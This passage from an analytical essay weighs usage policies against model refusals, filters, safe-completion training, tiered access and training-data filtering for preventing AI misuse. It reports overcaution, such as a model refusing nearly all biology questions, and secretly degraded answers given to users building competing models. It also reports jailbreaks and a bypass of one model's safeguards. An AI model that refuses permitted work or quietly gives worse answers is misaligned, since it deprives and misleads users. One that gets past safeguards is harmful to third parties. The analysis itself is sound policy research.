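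A bill in the U.S. Congress, the AI LEAD Act, would go further. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. It would let people sue AI companies under federal product liability law and stop those companies from using contract terms to waive people's rights or unreasonably limit liability for harm. The bill would mainly help users, not third parties like the grandmother. It went to the Senate Judiciary Committee and will lapse unless Congress passes it before the current session ends in January 2027.

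### When a prohibition counts

These laws vary in whether they give a prohibition more credit when it is specific, when the company passes it down the supply chain, and when the company acts on breaches it knows about. Specificity matters in most of them. The Commission wants limits that a provider describes concretely and repeats everywhere, and Article 25 helps only a company that has "clearly specified" its exclusion. A general ban on illegal or irresponsible use would probably not meet either requirement. Passing the prohibition down the supply chain matters in the annexes and in California's rule about licensees.

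The laws are much less consistent about requiring action on known breaches. The ban on intimate images and the California marking rule both require it. Article 25 and the rule about the European market don't mention it, and Texas doesn't require a prohibition at all.

The difference seems to depend on who would receive the duty. When an employer misuses a writing assistant, or a Brazilian firm takes a model into Spain, the law can rely on the original company's prohibition and transfer the duty to an identifiable business that regulators can inspect and fine. When a boy with a photograph breaks the rule, nobody suitable can take over the duty, so it stays with the company, which is judged on what it did to stop him. The Texas Act doesn't fit this explanation, but it mostly lists forbidden intentions and hardly divides up duties of care.

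A company may still be to blame after the law has moved its duty to someone else. Regulators need to know whom to inspect, so a law has to name one company as the provider even when two behaved badly. A writing-assistant company could satisfy Article 25 with one clear sentence and still be at fault for ignoring what it could see its customers doing. A company can also break the law without deserving much blame. Under California's law, this would be true of a careful licensor that took five days instead of four to revoke a licence because the one person who could do it was ill.

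The laws are better evidence about what companies can reasonably do. An image company that says nobody could be expected to check for consent now has to explain why the European Union expects it. Similarly, a licensor that needs months to deal with a known breach has to justify taking longer than the four days California considers enough. The grandmother could make a similar point about the voice-cloning company, even though neither law was written for cases like hers.

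## How far refusals can stand in for a usage policy

Training a model to refuse is one of the safeguards the EU now lists for systems that could make intimate images. Unlike a usage policy, a refusal doesn't depend on anyone's agreement or honesty. The model can turn down the same request from a fraudster with a stolen password, a twelve-year-old on his father's account and an adult who has read the terms. If refusals worked perfectly, there would be so few forbidden uses that developers would have little reason to argue about who is to blame for them. But refusals fail, and they also stop honest people, largely because the model knows so little about the person asking.

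### Training and filtering

Klyman distinguishes usage policies, which govern users, from model behaviour policies, which govern the model. Developers often enforce their usage policies through model behaviour policies. Before releasing GPT-4, for example, OpenAI removed some erotic material from the training data and then trained the model to refuse direct requests for advice on breaking the law. But the two kinds of policy don't match exactly. Many developers train their models to be polite without forbidding users to ask for something rude.

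Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain how OpenAI does this training. In the first stage, researchers give a model a prompt on a sensitive subject along with the company's written rules on that subject, and the model reasons through the rules and answers. Another model, which also has the rules, filters out the unsafe answers. The researchers then train the new model on the remaining answers without showing it the rules, so that it learns to apply them from memory. In the second stage, the model answers many prompts, each answer is scored, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more common. Under OpenAI's older method, the score for a harmful request depended on whether the model had refused.

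Refusal training gives a model a strong habit, but not a list of forbidden requests that it checks each time. Yuan and colleagues show that o3, an earlier OpenAI model, refused a question about setting off fireworks material when the wording sounded malicious, but fully answered a request for the same information when it sounded like an engineering exercise. The model had learned to judge the asker's apparent intention, which it could infer only from the wording.

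Filters work outside the main model and are often smaller AI models. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added filters for hacking, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model by collecting its answers. If one flags a request, a less capable model answers instead and the user is notified. A filter can catch a harmful request that the main model would have accepted, and the developer can retrain the filter without retraining the model.

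The model and the filter both work from the text of the conversation and any files the user has uploaded. Neither can usually tell who the user is, what he will do with the answer, or whether the people in his photographs consented to their use. He can claim to be a doctor, but the model can't check his licence. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reports that the model accepted claims of authorisation it couldn't verify somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5, another recent model. The model can refuse openly dangerous requests, but it usually can't tell which of the people making ordinary requests intend harm.

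### How reliable refusals are

Most of the published figures come from companies testing their own models. *Section 8* summarizes part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic released to a limited group in April 2026. It reports that the model responded harmlessly to 97.84% of requests that broke the rules, compared with about 99.2% for the older, less capable Claude Opus 4.6. That is roughly 22 harmful responses per 1,000 such requests, up from 8.

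Later models have not improved steadily. Anthropic reports that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in its coding tool much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more harmless ones. It reports that Opus 5 did better, with high rates of harmless response and among the lowest rates of unnecessary refusal of any recent model. The September results for Mythos 5.1 were mixed. It rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive subjects, but it gave bad answers to harmful ones somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. The safety instructions that Anthropic adds on its own website reduced the problem, which suggests that a business using the same model without such instructions would get bad answers more often.

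These tests mostly measure how a model responds to an ordinary harmful request, and a criminal may be more persistent. Testers therefore also look for "universal jailbreaks", methods that get past a model's safeguards on almost any request. Anthropic offered outsiders a reward for finding one in Fable 5, and more than 1,000 hours of testing produced none. One outside partner found that the model complied with no harmful single requests about cyberattacks, even when the partner combined them with any of 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief first period of testing. Anthropic thinks preventing all universal jailbreaks is probably impossible, and aims to make them slow and expensive enough that it can detect them before anyone uses them widely.

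A clean test result can miss serious weaknesses. A technique for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards soon emerged, after which the US government imposed export controls and Anthropic suspended access to the model. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reports that the model returned around 1 July with a new filter that blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The filter is a good repair, but it covers a technique that somebody had already found.

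Safeguards seem to be getting harder to break. In December 2025 the UK AI Security Institute reported that it had found universal jailbreaks for every system it had tested. But finding one for biological misuse took its experts about ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later. A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to beat will stop nearly all casual offenders but not a well-funded group, so a company can't treat refusals as proof that nobody got past them.

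### A million requests

Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes blocks many more honest people than criminals, because honest people are so much more numerous. Software that flags threats of violence has the same problem. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 100 are harmful, and that its filter catches 90% of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of the others. The filter stops 90 harmful requests and blocks 9,999 honest ones, or about 111 for each harmful request it stops.

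The company could try to improve the filter by catching more harmful requests or by blocking fewer honest ones:

| Share of harmful requests caught | Share of honest requests blocked | Harmful requests stopped | Honest requests blocked | Honest requests blocked per harmful one stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 111 |
| 99% | 1% | 99 | 9,999 | 101 |
| 90% | 0.1% | 90 | about 1,000 | 11 |

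Catching nearly every harmful request barely changes the ratio of false alarms to harmful requests caught, whereas cutting false alarms by nine-tenths cuts the ratio by nine-tenths. But catching more harmful requests can still be worthwhile. If the extra nine requests were for help with a massacre, refusing them would matter much more than the convenience of a few thousand people.

Whether 111 wrongly blocked people is too many depends on how much harm the blocking does and how much it prevents. Suppose a wrongly blocked person loses five minutes, worth $2, before getting an answer elsewhere. Stopping one harmful request then costs honest users $222. If one harmful request in 50 would have led to a $5,000 fraud, stopping a request saves only $100 on average, and the filter does more harm than good. If one request in a million would have led to an attack that killed 1,000 people, stopping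 a request saves a thousandth of a life on average. Governments routinely spend several thousand dollars to prevent that much expected loss of life, so the filter would be well worth having.

Anthropic seems to have reasoned this way about biology. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked because misuse could be catastrophic and the alternative was delaying release by weeks or months. In August it retrained the filter, which reduced biology-related switches to the weaker model by about 85%. If the hypothetical filter's false alarms fell by 85% and it still caught as many harmful requests, it would block about 17 honest requests for each harmful one.

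Users also lose less when they get a weaker answer than when they get none. Someone who asks Fable 5 about his blood test and gets a reply from Claude Opus 5 instead may not mind much, but someone trying to design a drug will.

### Grok in January 2026

In January 2026, users got Grok to publish sexualised pictures of minors and edits that put real people in revealing clothing. xAI's acceptable-use policy already banned sexualising children and depicting real people pornographically, but Grok did not effectively refuse the requests. Elon Musk, who controls xAI, wrote that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it.

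Punishing the users was reasonable, but it couldn't undo the harm. A girl whose classmates have already shared the picture gains little when the boy who asked for it loses his account. Only the company could add the technical limits it announced about two weeks later, and it could have added them before the first picture.

Regulators in Britain, the European Union and California also opened investigations that month, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok. The British and European investigations concerned what X had done to assess and reduce the risks, so the company couldn't answer them just by showing that users had broken its terms. The EU's new ban on such systems requires similar precautions from every provider.

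Refusals are best suited to cases like this. The harm begins when the picture is made, and the victim never dealt with the company, so she can't protect herself by reading the terms, choosing another product or checking an output for errors. A refusal protects her without her having to find out who made the picture, persuade a company to act or go to court. It also keeps the boy, who may be foolish rather than wicked, from doing something he would regret for years.

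### Whether a model can be safe

In *AI safety is not a model property*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2024) argue that developers can't solve misuse by changing their models, because whether an output is harmful usually depends on context the model doesn't have. A phishing email may say only that a project is due and that the recipient should open a link. The harm is in the page behind the link, which the model never receives, so it could refuse to write every phishing email only by refusing to write emails at all.

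Narayanan and Kapoor make similar arguments about other kinds of misuse. Somebody who wants to mislead people about vaccines can ask for accurate summaries of news stories and add the misleading context himself. A student can ask for an essay without mentioning that it is homework. They conclude that the main defences, such as scanners that check incoming email, should be where attackers use the output. They also think reviewing accounts afterwards is easier than judging requests one by one, because an investigator can look at hundreds of requests together and may know what happened next.

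They make exceptions for sexual images of children and for long copyrighted passages that the model has memorised. They say a model should refuse to produce such material because it is harmful whatever anybody does with it. They first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, then corrected themselves, because a model can't tell whether the person shown has consented. They still think a developer may reasonably have its model refuse to make any nudes, since the public loses much less from that than from a model refusing to write any emails.

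Cullen (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied to Narayanan and Kapoor that some safety measures make sense in the model and others in the product or its setting, and that blanket statements either way don't help. The correction is modest, since Narayanan and Kapoor didn't say that training models to refuse was useless. They and Cullen disagree mostly about how many exceptions there are to the claim that safety is not a model property.

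Refusals should be able to prevent more misuse now than in 2024, for two reasons. First, Anthropic now says that Fable 5 outperforms experts on some highly complex biological tasks and could give malicious users abilities they couldn't get anywhere else, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor thought in 2024 that chatbots gave would-be bioterrorists little that they couldn't find on the internet. Second, many AI systems now carry out whole jobs instead of writing one piece of text. A system that writes a phishing email, builds the fake login page and collects the passwords has most of the context that a model asked only for the email would lack.

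But their point about context has held up well. They predicted that the only way to guarantee a model wouldn't help bioterrorists was for it to refuse all help with bioengineering, and Anthropic did something close to this when it launched Fable 5. Anthropic explained that good and bad research can be very hard to tell apart. Scientists who make live vaccines have to grow the germ they want to protect people from, and the blood-pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

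Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that people like to treat safety as a property of the model because it makes responsibility simple, since companies are then liable only if the model's guarantees fail. A company that once said "we prohibited it" could then say "our model refuses it", and blame the user for getting round the refusal. This is a better defence, because refusals also affect users who ignore the terms. But it doesn't cover misuse the model couldn't recognise, such as the polite invoice reminder with the fraudster's bank details. Narayanan and Kapoor think that developers morally ought to bear some of the cost of harmful uses because they profit from the good ones, and that no safeguard in the model will remove this obligation.

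### Who loses when a model refuses

Broad refusals often hurt experts most, because their work requires them to ask about dangerous things. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by the company Vals AI. It refused about 35% of the long practical tasks in another test, and its filters sometimes flagged ordinary science questions as cybersecurity or biology. Anthropic's August changes let healthcare professionals get more help with clinical work, but the company acknowledged that Fable 5 still wasn't usable for professional biology research or drug development.

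Delaying a medicine also harms people, although nobody can identify them. A company will hear about it if its model helps a poisoner, but it probably won't hear about a treatment that arrived a year late because a laboratory had to use a weaker model. This gives companies another reason, besides the fear of lawsuits, to refuse too much, at least in subjects where one disaster would be public. Commercial pressure pushes the other way, since customers leave a product that keeps refusing their requests, but there is no reason to expect the two pressures to balance at the right point.

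Refusals also give developers more power than a usage policy does. Developers already decide alone what to forbid, and Klyman adds that strict enforcement can keep out researchers as well as wrongdoers. A person who thinks a rule in a usage policy is silly can break it and defend himself if the company objects, but he can't do that when a filter blocks his request.

Anthropic gave its critics a good example in June, when it released Fable 5 and limited the model's usefulness for people developing advanced language models, without telling them when the limits were applied. Willison (2026), a blogger, quoted the company's explanation that its terms already forbade customers to use Claude to build competing models, and that enforcing the rule through safeguards would avoid helping those most willing to break it. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limits to affect about 0.03%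 of traffic. After complaints, the company made them visible, and a spokesperson said "We made the wrong tradeoff".

This refusal stood in for a usage policy, but the rule it enforced protects the company at least as much as the public. Secrecy made it worse, because a user who gets an honest refusal can complain or go to a competitor, whereas one who gets a deliberately poor answer may rely on it. A company that enforces its policy through the model should at least tell people when it does so.

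Henderson and Lemley would prefer governments to decide what usage policies prohibit. Having governments also decide what models refuse works for sexual images of children, which are illegal almost everywhere, but it is less attractive as a general solution. A government that can order every chatbot to refuse a subject can control what people learn much more thoroughly than any single company can. Klyman describes Chinese guidance from February 2024 that lists 31 risks developers must guard against, including content that would "subvert state power".

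### Partial answers and approved users

Yuan and colleagues' main proposal is to train models to do more than either answer fully or refuse. OpenAI calls this method safe completions and used it for GPT-5 in 2025. The model learns to judge whether its answer would be dangerous, and to depend less on guessing what the user intends. It may answer in full, give only general information, or decline while explaining why and suggesting something safer. If asked how car thieves work, it can give a broad overview of well-known methods but not instructions. If the user says he wants to hurt somebody, the model should refuse even the overview.

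During training, each answer gets a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is *h* × *s*. In an invented example, a complete answer to a dangerous question gets 1 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, a bare refusal gets 0.1 and 1, and a general explanation with a safer alternative gets 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0, 0.1 and 0.6, so training favors the explanation. If the question is harmless, a complete answer gets 1 for both and earns the maximum reward of 1.

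OpenAI tested safe-completion training on about 9,000 sensitive prompts from real ChatGPT users. GPT-5 gave safe answers more often than o3, by 9 percentage points on ambiguous requests and 10 on malicious ones. Because GPT-5 was also a better model in other ways, Yuan and colleagues trained two more models that differed only in their safety training. In that comparison, the new method improved safety on ambiguous requests but made little difference on malicious ones, with a small decline on requests about crime. Human reviewers then compared the two models on 2,000 prompts. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% of the refusing model's, and found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusing model more helpful in 30%.

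The new models' unsafe answers were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers were graded in the two more serious categories of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. These percentages cover only the unsafe answers, and a model did the grading, but they suggest that mistakenly giving a partial answer does less harm than mistakenly giving a complete one.

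Later researchers have tried to combine the two approaches. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) adjusts the model as it writes so that a refusal comes with an explanation and a constructive alternative. This helps honest people who are refused, but the model still refuses the same requests.

Safe completions suit a system that can't identify its users, because the developer can consider what anyone could do with an answer. They don't help with the invoice reminder, which almost anyone would use harmlessly. They also don't help the vaccine researcher, who needs the details that the model leaves out.

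Anthropic handles the researcher's case by finding out who she is. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 9 November 2026) describes two products with the same underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards for cybersecurity and biology and is available to everyone. Mythos has looser ones, and organisations doing cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for it. On a test of scientific research tasks, Fable scored 74.6% and Mythos 75.3%, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The safeguards therefore seem to do little to hinder ordinary scientific work, although these scores don't show their effect on subjects Fable won't handle at all.

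Anthropic also keeps records of what approved users do, and *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that both versions require it to keep this data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring. For customers who need zero data retention, Anthropic is developing a system that runs automated checks on records stored on the customer's own computers. If this works, customers with confidential data will no longer have to choose between privacy and monitoring.

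Tiered access gives the company some of the context that a conversation lacks, but it doesn't remove the need for judgement. An approved laboratory can employ someone who intends to poison people, while a chemist without an institution, or a small hospital in a country the company knows little about, may never get approval. Anthropic also decides who qualifies, although it consulted the US government when expanding access to Mythos. Still, if an approved user causes harm, the company can explain whom it trusted and why, which is a much better answer to the victim than citing a clause in the terms.

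### A rule for choosing

The evidence suggests a simple rule. A developer should rely on refusal where the harm is grave, falls on third parties and would be wrong in nearly any context. Where context decides whether a use is wrong, it should rely on its usage policy, identity checks and monitoring. The rule gives sensible answers in some cases and doubtful ones in others:

| Request | What the rule recommends | Does this seem right? |
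|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of a child | Refuse | Yes |
| A murder scene for a novel | Allow, under the policy | Yes |
| A polite reminder about an invoice | Allow, and monitor for fraud | Yes |
| A copy of a named person's voice | Allow, with a check for consent | Yes |
| A nude picture of a real person | Allow, with a check for consent | Only if the check is reliable |
| Detailed help with a dangerous virus | Allow, and monitor | No |
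| Ways to kill oneself | Allow, under the policy | No |

Some adults consent to nude pictures of themselves, so generating one can't be called wrong in nearly every context. Narayanan and Kapoor's footnote suggests a better test, which is how much honest people would lose if the model refused everyone. Customers of an ordinary image generator lose very little if it won't undress real people. A service designed for adults who want such pictures of themselves can't refuse everyone, so it would need a reliable check for consent, as the EU's new rules expect.

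A vaccine laboratory can legitimately use help with the virus, but the same help would be catastrophic in the wrong hands. Monitoring would be useless if the company discovered the misuse only after an outbreak. When a mistake would be irreversible, the model should answer only people whose identity and work the company has already checked, which is roughly how Anthropic divides Fable from Mythos. A user's own statement that he works in a laboratory isn't enough.

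The rule can't protect only third parties, because a suicidal boy like Adam Raine isn't an adult freely taking a risk. The model should decline to discuss suicide methods, but keep talking to the user and encourage them to get help.

Under the revised rule, the company should refuse a request when the harm would be grave for third parties or for users who can't look after themselves, and refusing everyone would burden honest people little compared with the harm it prevents. If refusing would burden honest people a lot and the harm could be catastrophic, the company should first check who is asking. Otherwise, it should allow the request and enforce its policy afterwards.

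Like the earlier test for a consent check, this rule requires comparing the downsides of each option, so people will disagree about borderline cases. Bloomberg's editors might want a chatbot to discuss terrorists' methods more freely than a school would. Both could be right, because they have different users, and a deployer often knows much more about its users than the developer does. Developers could therefore let deployers loosen or tighten the less serious refusals, provided that the deployer accepts the duty to check who is using the product. They shouldn't let anyone switch off the refusal to sexualise children.

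The voice-cloning company can use all of these measures. It should refuse to copy a voice until the speaker has passed the consent check. It can scan scripts for stories about a relative in jail who needs money, but a radio play might contain the same words, so having an employee review the account would be better than blocking the script automatically. It also needs the usage policy so that it can fairly close the account of someone who gets the speaker's consent and then uses the voice to cheat people.

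### When the model can be downloaded

The rule assumes that the developer can still see how the model is used, which isn't true of an open-weight model. Such a model may still refuse harmful requests, but people who have the parameters can usually train it not to. Refusals in a downloaded model therefore protect against very little besides casual misuse by people who run it unmodified.

A safeguard lasts longer if the model never learned the dangerous material. In 2025 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute reported filtering text related to biological weapons out of a model's training data. The model resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (fragments of words) of such text, far more than models whose developers had added safeguards after training. The filtering did not noticeably reduce its general abilities.

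This is the most encouraging result so far for open-weight models, but the experiment used fairly small models, and somebody with more money could train for longer. Filtering works by removing knowledge, so it protects against misuse only if that knowledge is rare and the model can't get it from elsewhere. It wouldn't stop a model from writing phishing emails, because that takes only the ability to write emails.

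The developer of an image generator can leave nude photographs out of the training data, as Stability AI says it did with unsafe images, so that the published model is bad at making nudes. Someone else can still add the ability by training the model on other pictures, but that person has then contributed that part of the harm. If the developer instead trains on nudes and relies on refusals that others can remove, the developer has contributed it.
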